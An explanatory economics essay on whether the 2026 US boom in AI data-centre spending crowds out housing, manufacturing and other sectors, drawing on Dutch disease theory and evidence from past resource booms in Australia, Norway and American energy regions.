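# Does an AI Capital Spending Boom Crowd Out the Rest of the Economy?

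## What crowding out means and how large the AI spending is

AI capital spending is what companies spend on long-lived assets for artificial intelligence, mainly data centres, the servers and chips inside them, and the power and network equipment they need. In the United States it reached roughly 2 to 2.5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year) in 2026. Most of it comes from a few very large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion from four of them (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) between July and September 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Economists disagree about how much of this spending adds to what the economy would have done anyway, and how much takes money, workers, land, electricity and chips that other industries would have used.

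In August 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted the economist Neil Dutta on "a bit of crowding out" from AI. By the autumn of 2026, AI construction was growing while most other building was shrinking. Data-centre construction, which had overtaken office construction only in April 2025, ran at an annual rate of $105 billion in October, according to Peck (2026) in *Data center boom stays red-hot*. Jason Furman, once President Obama's chief economist, reported in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that factory building had fallen 22 percent in a year after adjusting for costs, and office and warehouse building 13 percent each. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, summarised the first official estimate for the third quarter, in which business investment grew at a 12.7 percent annual rate and home building fell at a 3.3 percent rate. In October the economist Paul Krugman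 argued in *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026) that the AI boom was already squeezing investment in the rest of the economy.

AI spending and housing moving in opposite directions does not establish that one caused the other. Ma (2026), in *U.S. economy hits pivotal milestone*, points out that the housing market has been largely frozen since 2022, when the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) raised interest rates to fight inflation. Most of the AI money arrived later. Showing that a data centre displaced a row of houses requires estimating the counterfactual, what would have happened without the AI boom, because nobody can observe it.

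### Crowding out, crowding in and full employment

Crowding out happens when a rise in one kind of spending lowers other spending by raising the price of something both need. Economists mostly use the term for government deficits. In Krugman's version, the private sector is already using all the credit available at the going interest rate, so a government has to offer a higher rate to borrow more, and some firms then drop their plans. Private spending has the same effect when, for example, a data-centre developer bids up the price of credit, land or electricians for other buyers.

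Crowding in is the opposite of crowding out. It occurs when a rise in one kind of spending raises other spending by increasing demand or productivity. Which of the two occurs depends mostly on whether the economy is at full employment. At full employment, few workers and machines are idle, so one sector can expand quickly only by drawing them from others.

If a data-centre contractor hires an electrician who has been out of work for six months, no other site loses her. She also starts spending her wages, so the café down the road hires a second cook and buys another oven, an effect called crowding in. If every electrician in the county already has a job, the contractor can get one only by paying more than a housebuilder pays, and she leaves a row of houses half wired. The housebuilder can match the wage and charge more for the houses, wait, or build fewer of them. The higher wage means the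 data centre is built partly at the expense of housing. Over several years, higher pay also brings apprentices into the trade, which is why the definition includes the word "quickly".

The United States was close to full employment in late 2026 by the usual measure, with unemployment at 4.0 percent in November. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes a note by Carl Weinberg of the consultancy High Frequency Economics, who called the economy "at or very near full employment". Furman likewise holds that the AI boom hit an economy already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, with inflation above its target. Other numbers in the November jobs report fit this view less well. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, and unemployment fell because some 178,000 people left the labour force. Hourly pay rose 3 percent over a year in which prices rose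 3.7 percent, and employers competing for scarce staff would normally raise pay faster. Probably few people are idle, and any bidding wars for staff are limited to particular trades.

A single input can run short long before the whole economy reaches full employment. Memory-chip factories and power lines take years to build, so data centres can leave carmakers or households short of chips or electricity even while many people are looking for work.

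### Measuring the spending

The US national accounts, the official statistics that add up to GDP, have no separate category for AI. *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) explains that they put data-centre buildings in one category and the computers inside them in another, along with office laptops and printers. Every total for AI spending is therefore an estimate, and published totals differ by hundreds of billions of dollars.

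Most of the figures in the headlines come from company accounts. In Fitzgerald's October tally, Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Google $195 to 205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 to 145 billion, a total of $720 to 740 billion. Microsoft had cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Ma reports that S&P Global, the credit-rating firm, also includes Oracle and SpaceX and puts the total at $870 billion for 2026, up from $470 billion in 2025, and at more than $1.3 trillion for 2027.

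These totals are worldwide, so a data centre in Ireland counts the same as one in Ohio. They also include spending that has little to do with AI. For example, Amazon spent $79 billion in the third quarter, including $51 billion by its cloud division. The totals leave out private companies and can miss data centres that hyperscalers lease from others. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that this leasing gap may widen as the practice spreads.

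Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) forecasts about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide, of which $581 billion, or 1.8 percent of GDP, is in the United States. It starts with the hyperscalers' spending and subtracts what they spent in 2022, on the view that nearly all the increase since then went to AI. It then adds spending by private and foreign companies and uses the announced locations of projects to divide the total by country. Analysts' usual forecast for the hyperscalers alone, $794 billion, is about $200 billion below Goldman's world total and about $200 billion above its US figure. Two cross-checks, one from the profits of companies that supply the build-out and one from official investment and trade data, gave nearly the same totals. Another Goldman note rounds the US figure to $600 billion and 2 percent of GDP, which Axios'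 *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) puts at a tenth of all business fixed investment.

Furman's figure is larger, roughly $840 billion a year or 2.5 percent of GDP, because it includes all US spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment. Some of that is ordinary office equipment that firms would have bought anyway. For his simulations he uses only the part above the 2015–2022 trend, which came to 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, compared with Goldman's 1.8 percent. Part of the difference is probably the baseline, since a rising trend subtracts more each year than a fixed 2022 level does. Goldman also starts from companies' total capital spending, while Furman counts only computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction.

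The 1.3 percent figure, about $440 billion a year, holds up fairly well to a rough check. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) uses a common rule of thumb that the building makes up a quarter of a data centre's cost and the equipment three quarters. By that rule, October's $105 billion of construction implies about $420 billion in total. In September 2025, Brandsaas and colleagues used the plans of individual projects to forecast $370 billion by the spring of 2026.

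| Measure | What it includes | Latest figure | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global, in Ma | All capital spending of six companies, worldwide | $870 billion (2026) | not comparable |
| Furman, broad | All US data centres, computers and communications equipment | $840 billion a year | 2.5% |
| Fitzgerald | All capital spending of four companies, worldwide | $720–740 billion (2026) | not comparable |
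| Goldman Sachs | US AI investment, above 2022 levels for the hyperscalers | $581 billion (2026) | 1.8% |
| Furman, narrow | US spending above the 2015–2022 trend | about $440 billion a year | 1.3% |
| Peck | US data-centre buildings only | $105 billion a year (October) | 0.3% |

Which measure to use depends on what is supposedly in short supply. For interest rates, the company totals are relevant, because lenders have to finance the hyperscalers wherever they build. For construction crews, the relevant measure is US construction alone, about an eighth of Furman's broad figure, because American builders compete for workers within the country. For the demand AI adds to the US economy, the figures that subtract a baseline come closest, because they exclude spending that would have happened without AI.

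### Why a $100 server can add $10 to GDP

Even the narrow figure overstates how much the spending adds to American production. Statisticians work out GDP by adding up purchases:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Net exports are exports minus imports. The accounts subtract imports because investment and consumption already include foreign goods, not because imports reduce what Americans produce.

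Suppose a company buys a server for $100, of which $90 pays for parts and assembly abroad. Investment rises by $100, net exports fall by $90, and GDP rises by $10. Furman puts the imported share at about 90 percent for computers and 80 percent for communications equipment, but only about 10 percent for construction, so $100 spent on construction would raise GDP by about $90.

In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, puts the cost of a typical 200-megawatt AI campus at $8.2 billion, with $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the facility and $0.4 billion for power connections. Using Furman's import shares, about $5.3 billion of that goes abroad and $2.9 billion pays for American production. The building and power work make up only a third of the cost but roughly four fifths of the American production.

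Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending nationwide goes to imports. That spending is 1.3 percent of GDP above trend, so about 1 percentage point goes to foreign equipment and about 0.3 adds directly to output. The latest quarterly figures show the same pattern. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised third-quarter growth from an annual rate of 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent, partly because of stronger investment. The economist Menzie Chinn, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), found that the revision raised both AI investment and AI-related imports, and that the two roughly offset each other in the growth figure.

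American firms do earn money at other stages. Chip design, cloud services and data centre operation are mainly domestic, while chip manufacturing and server assembly happen mostly abroad (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026).

Where equipment is made matters for crowding out. Making a server in Taiwan takes almost no American workers away from other jobs, but someone still has to finance the server, and it uses American electricity once it is running.

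### Railways, telecoms and AI

Van Nieuwerburgh puts US railway investment at an average of 2.4 percent of GDP from 1865 to 1890, and telecom and fibre investment at 0.8 percent from 1996 to 2003. On Furman's broad measure, AI spending is already about level with the railway average and three times the telecom average. But in January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements described the AI boom as half the size of the dot-com boom. They put AI investment at about 1 percent of GDP, using mid-2025 figures, and compared it with the 1990s rise in all information-technology investment, including software, which is a much larger category than telecom networks.

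The railways also sustained their spending for 25 years, while AI spending has been near this level for about one year. Van Nieuwerburgh projects an average of 2.8 percent of GDP for 2025 to 2032, assuming developers finish all 200 gigawatts of new capacity they might build. In the records that Brandsaas and colleagues studied, developers abandoned about a third of data-centre projects at the planning stage. If developers abandoned a third of the 200 gigawatts, the average would be about 1.9 percent, less than the railways and somewhat more than the 1.6 percent that the country spent on interstate highways between 1956 and 1973.

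## How a booming sector draws workers and money from the others

An industry that grows quickly can hurt other industries that neither buy from it nor sell to it. Economists worked out how by studying oil and gas. The Netherlands became a large exporter of natural gas in the 1960s, other Dutch exporters then lost ground, and in 1977 *The Economist* named the pattern Dutch disease. In October 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, applied the name to AI, arguing that it is absorbing capital, electricity and workers so fast that other sectors may struggle to compete for them (Stocktwits, *AI Boom Is Triggering ‘Dutch Disease’ In The US Economy*). A month later the public-radio programme Here & Now took up the same question in *Is the U.S. economy suffering from 'Dutch disease'?* (2026).

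Whether the name fits depends on the mechanism. *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (Corden and Neary, 1982) gives the standard account of it.

### Three sectors and two effects

Corden and Neary model a country with a booming sector, a lagging sector and a non-traded sector, which they call energy, manufacturing and services. They say the analysis applies equally to booms outside the extractive industries, such as when advanced industries displace older ones in Ireland, Japan or Switzerland. Energy and manufactured goods sell at world prices, which the country is too small to influence. Services, which include construction, sell only at home, so their price adjusts until home demand equals home supply. Workers move between sectors until the wage is the same everywhere. Capital can't move, because equipment built for one sector, such as a drilling rig, can't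 be used in another. Everyone has a job, and the country spends exactly what it earns.

The boom is a technical improvement that lets the energy sector produce more with the same workers and equipment. Each extra worker there now brings in more money, so energy firms raise pay and draw workers from the other two sectors. This is called the resource movement effect, and the part of it that draws workers out of manufacturing is called direct de-industrialisation.

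The boom has also made the country richer, and people spend some of the extra income on services, which is called the spending effect. Restaurants and housebuilders now have more customers and fewer staff, so they charge more. A rise in the price of local services relative to traded goods is a rise in the real exchange rate, and it can happen through higher local prices or a stronger currency. The higher price lets service firms pay the new wage and hire workers back. Manufacturers can't raise their prices in the same way because their customers can buy at the world price, so they lose workers a second time. This second loss is called indirect de-industrialisation.

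Manufacturing therefore shrinks regardless of which effect is larger, but services can grow or shrink depending on the balance between the two. Services would grow if the booming sector employed nobody, because there would be no resource movement effect, and would shrink if people spent none of their extra income on services.

### The model with 100 workers

Suppose each sector's output is its productivity, A, times the square root of the number of workers it employs, L:

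output = A × √L

The square root means that each extra worker adds less than the one before, since the sector's equipment is fixed. Firms hire until the last worker adds just enough sales to cover the wage. With p for the price of the product and w for the wage, that gives:

w = pA / (2√L), and so L = (pA / 2w)²

A sector's workforce is therefore proportional to the square of the product of its price and productivity. Each sector also pays half of its sales in wages, so its share of the workforce equals its share of national income. If households always spend 60 percent of their income on services, services will employ 60 percent of workers once prices have adjusted.

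Before the boom, 10 people work in energy, 30 in manufacturing and 60 in services. The boom then raises the energy sector's productivity by about 73 percent, which triples the number of workers it would hire at the old wage, from 10 to 30. If service prices don't change, the three sectors together would hire 120 workers at that wage, but there are only 100. The wage therefore rises by about 10 percent, and the workers split 25, 25 and 50. Manufacturing loses five workers and services lose ten through the resource movement effect.

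This split cannot last, because incomes have risen about 10 percent and households want about 10 percent more services, while service firms with 50 workers produce about 9 percent less than before. Service prices rise, and wages rise with them, until both are about 22 percent above their starting levels. By then the booming sector has 20 workers, manufacturing has 20, and services are back to their original 60. Manufacturing has lost five more workers, which brings its total loss to ten, a third of its workforce. Half of that loss is direct and half is indirect.

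The country as a whole is better off. It consumes as many services as before and 22 percent more traded goods, many of them imports that the extra energy exports pay for. Wages buy about 8 percent more overall. Manufacturing output falls by 18 percent, as do factory owners' profits measured in traded goods. Corden and Neary show that the real wage can instead fall when the spending effect dominates and workers spend most of their pay on services.

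Corden and Neary say a sector has declined if it is smaller than it would have been without the boom, so a growing economy could add manufacturing workers every year and still count as de-industrialising.

### What happens when capital moves too

Over a few years, capital does move between sectors, as machines wear out and their owners choose where to put the replacements. In the second version of Corden and Neary's model, manufacturing and services share a common pool of capital, and the result can reverse.

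Suppose manufacturing uses two machines per worker and services use one. The 90 workers outside the energy sector have 120 machines, and all the workers and machines are in use only if 30 people work in manufacturing and 60 in services. If the boom draws away five workers, the remaining 85 can keep all 120 machines running only if 35 work in manufacturing and 50 in services. Manufacturing grows because it uses more machines per worker. Corden and Neary call this "pro-industrialisation". The spending effect still works in the opposite direction, so the net result depends on which effect is stronger.

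A boom that takes capital instead of workers has the opposite effect. If the energy sector takes ten machines and no workers, the remaining 110 machines and 90 workers can all be employed only if 20 people work in manufacturing and 70 in services. Manufacturing loses a third of its workforce to services. The AI boom is closer to this case than to one in which the booming sector takes workers.

In a third version, capital moves freely among all three sectors. De-industrialisation is then certain only if manufacturing's capital per worker falls between that of the other two sectors. Corden and Neary conclude that there is only a "weak presumption" in favour of de-industrialisation.

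Other changes to the assumptions soften the squeeze on other sectors. If wages do not fall enough to employ everyone, the booming sector can hire unemployed workers, and the resource movement effect disappears, although the spending effect remains. In a 1984 follow-up, Corden let the higher wage attract immigrants, who hold down pay but also add to demand for local services and housing. He also let the country save part of its windfall abroad, which weakens the spending effect. A country therefore has a good deal of control over how much a boom squeezes its other sectors.

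### When the squeeze becomes a disease

In Corden and Neary's model, a boom always raises the country's total income, and the rise in the real exchange rate is how the economy reaches its new, richer balance. They do not consider this an illness, and they object to treating the rise as an independent cause of manufacturing's decline. *Searching for a New Theory of Dutch disease after Corden and Neary* recounts that Neary went further in a 1982 essay. He held that the decline needs correcting only if a country wants a large manufacturing sector for non-economic reasons, or if something such as sticky wages keeps workers from moving smoothly.

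That argument takes each sector's productivity as given. If factories instead get better at making things by making them, which economists call learning by doing, a boom that shrinks manufacturing for ten years also slows its productivity growth over that time. Van Wijnbergen's *The 'Dutch disease'* (1984) raised this concern about oil. High but temporary oil revenue draws people out of the traded industries, where technical progress tends to be fastest, and the country needs those industries again when the oil money ends. Krugman's *The narrow moving band, the Dutch disease, and the competitive consequences of Mrs. Thatcher* (1987) developed the idea in a model of trade with increasing returns to scale.

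In the example with 100 workers, if manufacturing productivity grows 2 percent a year with 30 workers and the growth rate is proportional to the workforce, it grows about 1.3 percent a year with 20. After three years manufacturing is about 2 percent less productive than it would have been, and after ten years about 6 percent. The gap remains when the workers return, because learning resumes at the old rate from a lower level. Lost learning is therefore serious in a long boom and fairly minor in a short one, unless the short boom closes whole industries.

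Factory closures also slow recovery. An existing factory will keep running as long as its sales cover wages and materials. Once its owner scraps it, nobody will rebuild it unless sales also cover the cost of construction. So a high real exchange rate can close a plant, and a return to the old rate may not bring it back. *Searching for a New Theory* calls this a ratchet and argues that it matters most in developing countries, which still need manufacturing to acquire technology and earn foreign currency.

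The earlier models all found that a windfall lowers productivity, but they assumed that only the traded sector learns by doing. Torvik (2001), in *Learning by doing and the Dutch disease*, identified this assumption as a weak point in the learning argument. He let both sectors learn and let some of each sector's learning pass to the other. In his model, workers who move into services make services more productive, so the price of services eventually falls relative to traded goods and the real exchange rate ends up lower than it began. Productivity and output in either sector can rise or fall, depending on how much each sector learns and how much it passes on.

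Torvik's model assumes that the windfall takes no work to obtain. *Dutch Disease Dynamics Reconsidered* (Bjørnland, Thorsrud and Torvik, 2018) adds learning in the booming sector itself. If oil companies and their suppliers learn difficult engineering, and other firms pick it up, moving workers into the boom can raise productivity elsewhere. The following year, Bjørnland and colleagues offered this as an explanation of why oil has been so good for Norway and, more recently, the United States. By this reasoning, an AI boom's effect on productivity depends on what workers learn in the industries they leave, what they learn in the ones they join, and how much of that learning spreads.

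### How far the AI build-out fits the model

Like a mine, a data centre under construction needs electricians, pipefitters and heavy equipment in one place, and its developer pays whatever it takes to get them. Once running, it also needs a great deal of power, as a smelter does.

Corden and Neary treat a rise in the price of an input as if the technology of every firm that uses it had got worse. A factory that pays more for electricity produces less per dollar of cost, so it can afford fewer workers. This always makes the squeeze on manufacturing worse. By the same reasoning, costlier memory chips hurt the carmakers and computer makers that Krugman lists among the industries harmed by the boom.

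The comparison is weaker in four ways. Data centres employ few people once they are open, most of their equipment comes from abroad, companies pay for them long before the revenue arrives, and other industries use what they produce. The table adjusts the 100-worker example to show the direction of each difference's effect. The numbers are illustrative, and the boom in the example is far larger, relative to the economy, than the real one.

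| Case | Booming sector | Manufacturing | Services | Price of services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 10 | 30 | 60 | – |
| Standard boom | 20 | 20 | 60 | +22% |
| Same extra output, no extra workers needed | 8 | 24 | 68 | +18% |
| Standard boom, extra profits go to foreign owners | 22 | 22 | 56 | +13% |
| Imported equipment, paid for out of home savings, no output yet | 11 | 33 | 56 | −9% |
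| Standard boom that also makes manufacturing 15% more productive | 17 | 23 | 60 | +32% |

*The A.I. Boom Is Masking Trump's Policy Blunders*, in The New York Times, cites Neel Kashkari, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, as saying that data centres take a lot of money to build but few workers to run. The resource movement effect is therefore concentrated in the construction years and weakens sharply afterwards. Corden and Neary thought Britain's North Sea oil was a similar case, with nearly all the pressure on manufacturing coming through spending. In the table, when a boom needs no extra workers, manufacturing still loses six people, compared with ten in the standard case, and services gain eight.

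The construction years also hurt different firms from those the model would predict. Builders belong to the non-traded sector, so data centre developers compete first with other customers for building work, including housebuilders. In the model, service firms lose workers at first, then raise their prices and win the workers back. Housebuilders can raise prices in the same way only if buyers can still afford the houses, which higher interest rates make less likely.

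**Imported equipment.** Furman assumes that three quarters of the extra spending goes to imports. If so, the resource movement effect in the United States is about a quarter as large as the headline spending suggests. Much of the rest occurs in the countries that make the equipment, above all Taiwan.

Imports can even reverse the spending effect during the build-out. Suppose a country buys equipment abroad worth about 7 percent of its income and pays by consuming less. Households cut back on services, service prices fall, and workers move into the industries that earn the foreign currency to pay for the equipment. In the table, manufacturing grows from 30 workers to 33. At the scale of the American build-out, with imports of about 1 percent of GDP, the gain would be less than half a worker in every hundred. There is no gain if foreigners lend the money, because nobody at home then has to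 cut back. Furman finds that the US trade deficit in AI equipment has surged while the deficit in everything else has shrunk. This is the direction we would expect from this mechanism, although tariffs could produce the same pattern.

In the model, people spend only what the boom has already earned, so an oil discovery funds its own spending effect. AI companies are instead spending ahead of revenue. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the capital spending of five of them (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) will exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, be more than their operations bring in.

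In an AI boom the spending effect arrives before the profits, because shareholders spend more as soon as their portfolios rise. Furman simulated this with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and found that the stock-market boom has added about as much to US GDP as the building of data centres has. *Energy and Resource Allocation* (Bruno and Sachs, 1982) had already extended the Dutch disease model to include forward-looking households and firms and international capital flows, so early spending of this kind is a familiar complication. The AI boom is less usual in how little of the underlying income exists yet. If the profits disappoint, shareholders will have spent more than their actual gains justified.

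A boom built with borrowed money also crowds out other sectors by raising interest rates, an effect Corden and Neary left out because the country in their model neither saves nor borrows. As the case of the ten machines shows, even a boom that hires nobody can take capital that other sectors would have used, and the sectors that need the most capital per worker shrink the most. Housing and car sales depend heavily on credit, and Slok says that high interest rates are hurting both while doing little to slow AI spending. This is probably the largest difference between the AI boom and classic Dutch disease. In the classic model exporters suffer and housebuilders do well, but in 2026 housebuilders have been among the worst hit.

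Foreign ownership would weaken the spending effect, because profits that leave the country do not raise local incomes. In the table, when foreigners own the extra profits, manufacturing loses eight workers and the price of services rises 13 percent instead of 22. American investors own most of the hyperscalers' shares, so this matters less in the United States than it would in a small country that hosts data centres for foreign companies.

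**AI as an input.** A gas discovery makes few factories more productive, since they can buy gas at the world price either way. AI could make them more productive. This is Corden and Neary's input-price argument in reverse, because AI would act as better technology for every sector that uses it. It would work against both forms of de-industrialisation. In the table, a 15 percent rise in manufacturing productivity brings factory output back to its level before the boom, with 23 workers instead of 30. Getting the other seven workers back would take a 73 percent rise, as large as the one in the booming sector.

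However, data centres take builders, power and savings now, while any productivity gains for other firms come later. Furman sees only small and debatable signs of such gains so far. Foreign manufacturers would benefit too, because a factory in Germany or South Korea can buy the same AI services. If AI makes manufacturers everywhere 15 percent more productive and competition lowers world prices to match, American manufacturing stays at 20 workers. Its customers get cheaper goods, but its output remains about 6 percent below where it was before the boom.

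## What past resource booms and busts did to other industries

Corden and Neary's model doesn't settle what happens to manufacturing, so economists have studied actual mining, oil and coal booms. Some use a model of a whole country's economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. Others compare places that have oil or coal with similar places that have none. Comparisons between counties mostly miss the effects of a stronger currency or higher interest rates, because those reach every county.

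### Australia's mining boom

In the decade to 2013 the world price of Australia's mining exports more than tripled, and mining investment rose from 2 percent of GDP to 8 percent. In *The Effect of the Mining Boom on the Australian Economy*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, Downes, Hanslow and Tulip (2014) used a quarterly model to simulate the economy without the boom. They estimated the boom's effect as the difference between the simulation and what actually happened. For the simulation, they first held world growth at its 2002 trend, which lowered mineral prices by about 40 percent. They then cut mineral prices by a further 25 percent, to return them to their 1985–2000 average. Finally, they removed the mining investment that prices and growth could not explain, such as projects that followed new gas-drilling technology.

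By 2013 Australia's resource boom had raised real household income per head by 13 percent and real wages by 6 percent, and had lowered unemployment by about 1.25 percentage points. It had also raised the real exchange rate by 44 percent, which made imports cheaper and reduced what exporters earned in Australian dollars. Australians bought perhaps 30 percent more cars than they otherwise would have. Farm exports were about 20 percent lower after a decade, and exports of services such as tourism also fell substantially.

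Manufacturing held up better than the exchange rate alone would suggest. In 2013, its output was about 5 percent lower than it would have been without the boom, and its employment was 9 percent lower. Mining companies were buying equipment and construction materials, and richer households were spending more, which offset much of the lost competitiveness. Mining companies' orders fade once the mines are finished, while the currency stays high. Downes and colleagues projected that manufacturing output would be 13 percent lower by 2016 and that the gap would keep widening after that.

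They also describe a 1987 study of North Sea oil by Charles Bean, which supports the same conclusion. Investment after the British discoveries raised demand for manufactured goods by more than the stronger pound reduced it. The oil-price rise of 1979–80 brought much less investment and left manufacturers worse off. By this reasoning, the AI boom should help manufacturers because it has so far consisted mostly of investment, but it helps only those that get the orders. For some large Australian gas projects, companies bought platforms and processing plants overseas and towed them to sites off the west coast, so little of the construction money reached Australian firms. An American data centre full of servers from Taiwan is closer to the Australian case.

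Australia departed furthest from the classic model in housebuilding. Demand for housing surged and rents rose quickly, but after 2009 the boom reduced homebuilding because interest rates were rising in response to the tight labour market. By 2013 they were almost 2 percentage points higher than they would have been without the boom. Slok describes the same channel for American housing in 2026.

The Australian boom was much bigger than the American one. Mining investment rose by 6 percent of GDP, while Furman estimates that AI spending is 1.3 percent of GDP above trend. If the effects scaled with investment, AI would have raised interest rates by about 0.4 percentage points and lowered manufacturing output by about 1 percent. These estimates are very rough and probably too high, because investment was only part of what raised the Australian currency. World growth, mineral prices and unexplained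 investment contributed similar amounts, and AI has not brought the United States anything like Australia's tripling of export prices.

Downes and colleagues are more confident about the pattern than about the sizes. They set the exchange-rate response partly from other research because currency data are too noisy to estimate it precisely. They also point out that manufacturing's share of the Australian economy had been shrinking for decades, and that the boom's contribution was small by comparison.

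### Spillovers in Norway and Australia

A mining boom could also make other industries more productive, as Torvik's work on learning suggests. *Boom or gloom?* (Bjørnland and Thorsrud, 2014) used a statistical model of a large set of industry data from Norway and Australia to separate the effects of growth in the resource sector from those of commodity prices, world demand and activity in the rest of the economy. It found that growth in the resource sector raised productivity in other sectors. An earlier version, on Norway alone, reported "substantial spillover effects on the non-oil sectors".

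A rise in commodity prices unrelated to world growth was less favourable. In Australia it crowded out other traded industries, and Bjørnland and Thorsrud conclude that research on Dutch disease needs to distinguish windfalls due to higher production from those due to higher prices. Bean's British result fits that distinction. The AI boom is of the first, more favourable kind, since companies are building more rather than earning more from what they already had. But industry totals don't show how the gains spread from one sector to another, so it is hard to say whether gains from data centres would spread too.

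### Oil and gas counties in the United States

Allcott and Keniston (2014), in *Dutch Disease or Agglomeration?*, estimated how much recoverable oil and gas lay under each American county in 1960. They followed some 3,000 counties from 1969 to 2014, through two booms and a bust, to see whether those with more oil and gas grew faster whenever the industry was growing nationally. The location of the oil and gas depended on geology, not on local economic conditions.

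National employment in oil and gas rose from under 400,000 in the early 1970s to more than a million in the early 1980s. A national boom of about that size raised earnings per worker by 1.8 percent, total employment by 2.8 percent and housing rents by 2.7 percent in a county with one standard deviation more oil and gas than another, relative to the other county. One standard deviation is roughly $6 million to $9 million worth of oil and gas per square mile. Manufacturing employment also rose, by 2.9 percent, although the simple model predicts that it should have shrunk.

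Allcott and Keniston could explain this because they had confidential census records for individual factories. Factories that sold to the oil industry or bought from it grew in number, mostly because new ones opened. Factories with nearby customers, such as ready-mixed concrete plants, hired more people at their existing sites. The factories that shrank sold to the whole country and had no link to oil. Corden and Neary's prediction was therefore right for the kind of firm they had in mind, but by Allcott and Keniston's classification, such firms provided only about half of manufacturing jobs in the late 1960s.

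The squeeze on the factories that shrank was also mild. In the boom of 2007 to 2014, earnings per worker were about 2.3 percent higher in counties with more oil and gas. Labour costs are about a quarter of a manufacturer's revenue, so this raised costs by about 0.6 percent of revenue. A 44 percent rise in the currency, as in Australia, is a much larger problem. Allcott and Keniston compare counties within one country, where everyone uses the same dollar, so they could not have found an effect like Australia's even if there had been one. Their study provides good evidence on competition for workers and land but almost none on competition for money.

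They also tested whether booms reduce learning in manufacturing. Factories that sold nationally contracted during booms, but their productivity did not fall. This is evidence against lost learning in a single county, where the contraction is small and a factory can presumably learn from firms elsewhere. A whole country that loses an industry might do worse. They found little sign that workers brought skills from oil and gas into manufacturing. Of the 281,301 manufacturing workers in a national survey, only 220 had moved from oil and gas, 130 of them into refining.

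Much of the money from the shale boom stayed near the wells. *The Local Economic Impact of Coal Mine Closures*, by Nason, Scavette and Stephens (2026), cites a 2017 estimate by Feyrer and colleagues that each million dollars of fuel generated $243,000 in wages, $117,000 in royalties and about 2.5 jobs within 100 miles. But Han, Winters and Betz (2026) note in *Do Prior Residents Benefit from Energy Booms?* that temporary migrants and long-distance commuters often took the new jobs, so it is less clear how much of the wages went to local residents.

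### Coal in Appalachia and the Alaska pipeline

Coal prices jumped in 1970 and again after the 1973 oil embargo, stayed high for several years and then fell through the 1980s. *The Economic Impact of the Coal Boom and Bust* (Black, McKinnish and Sanders, 2004) compares 32 coal counties with 139 counties of similar size that had no coal, all in Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia. Each coal county drew at least a tenth of its earnings from coal in 1969.

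Every ten mining jobs created in the coal boom brought fewer than two more in construction, retail and services. Manufacturing employment hardly changed, although manufacturers had to raise pay. Employment seems to have held up partly because the mines did not have to hire workers away from local factories. Mining required few qualifications at the time, and it drew men who would otherwise have left the region for work, as well as others who had left and came back. The coal counties also had little manufacturing to lose. It supplied 15 percent of their earnings in 1969, against 28 percent in the comparison counties, possibly because coal had crowded it out long before.

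Black and colleagues compare their results with William Carrington's 1996 study of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, built between 1974 and 1977. The project added 50,000 jobs each summer to a state that had only 95,000 jobs in 1970. Almost all of its skilled workers came from Texas and Oklahoma. Most other sectors grew strongly, except manufacturing and government. Data-centre construction looks more like the pipeline than like coal mining, because it offers a few years of well-paid work to skilled crews who often come from elsewhere. One state can bring in welders from others, but a build-out in many states at once must draw on the same national pool.

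### After the bust

The 1980s bust hurt other local employment more than the boom had helped it. For every ten mining jobs lost, another 3.5 disappeared in construction, shops and services, twice the number that ten new mining jobs had created. Black and colleagues think migration explains much of the difference. Many more people left during the bust than had arrived during the boom. Relative to the comparison counties, the coal counties lost about a fifth of the men who had been aged 10 to 19 in 1980.

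The table below shows their estimates of hourly pay for men aged 25 to 55 in coal areas relative to areas without coal. These estimates give some idea of who benefited.

| Sector | Boom (1970–80) | Bust (1980–90) | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | +27% | −9% | +18% |
| Construction | +15% | −4% | +10% |
| Services | +10% | −8% | +2% |
| Retail | +12% | −13% | −1% |
| Manufacturing | +6% | −13% | −7% |

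*Approximate percentages, from differences in logarithms. The last column adds the other two before rounding.*

Miners and builders kept most of their gains, while manufacturing workers gained least and ended up behind. Some of the miners' lasting gain reflects a change in the workforce, since mines that automated in the 1980s hired workers with more education. The census areas also changed between decades, so the last column is only a rough guide.

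Jacobsen and Parker (2016), in *Resource booms leave regions worse off once they fade out*, tracked oil-rich counties in the American West and nearby rural counties without oil from 1969 to 1998. At the height of the boom, income per head in the oil counties was more than 10 percent higher than before it. After the bust, it settled about 6 percent below where it would have been without the boom. Farm profits fell during the boom, as the Dutch disease model predicts, but Jacobsen and Parker give more weight to another cause of the long slump. Residents had invested in skills and equipment that only the boom could use, and they were slow to leave even as wages and profits fell. Jacobsen and Parker judge the total effect over the whole period "arguably positive", because the gains came first and were large.

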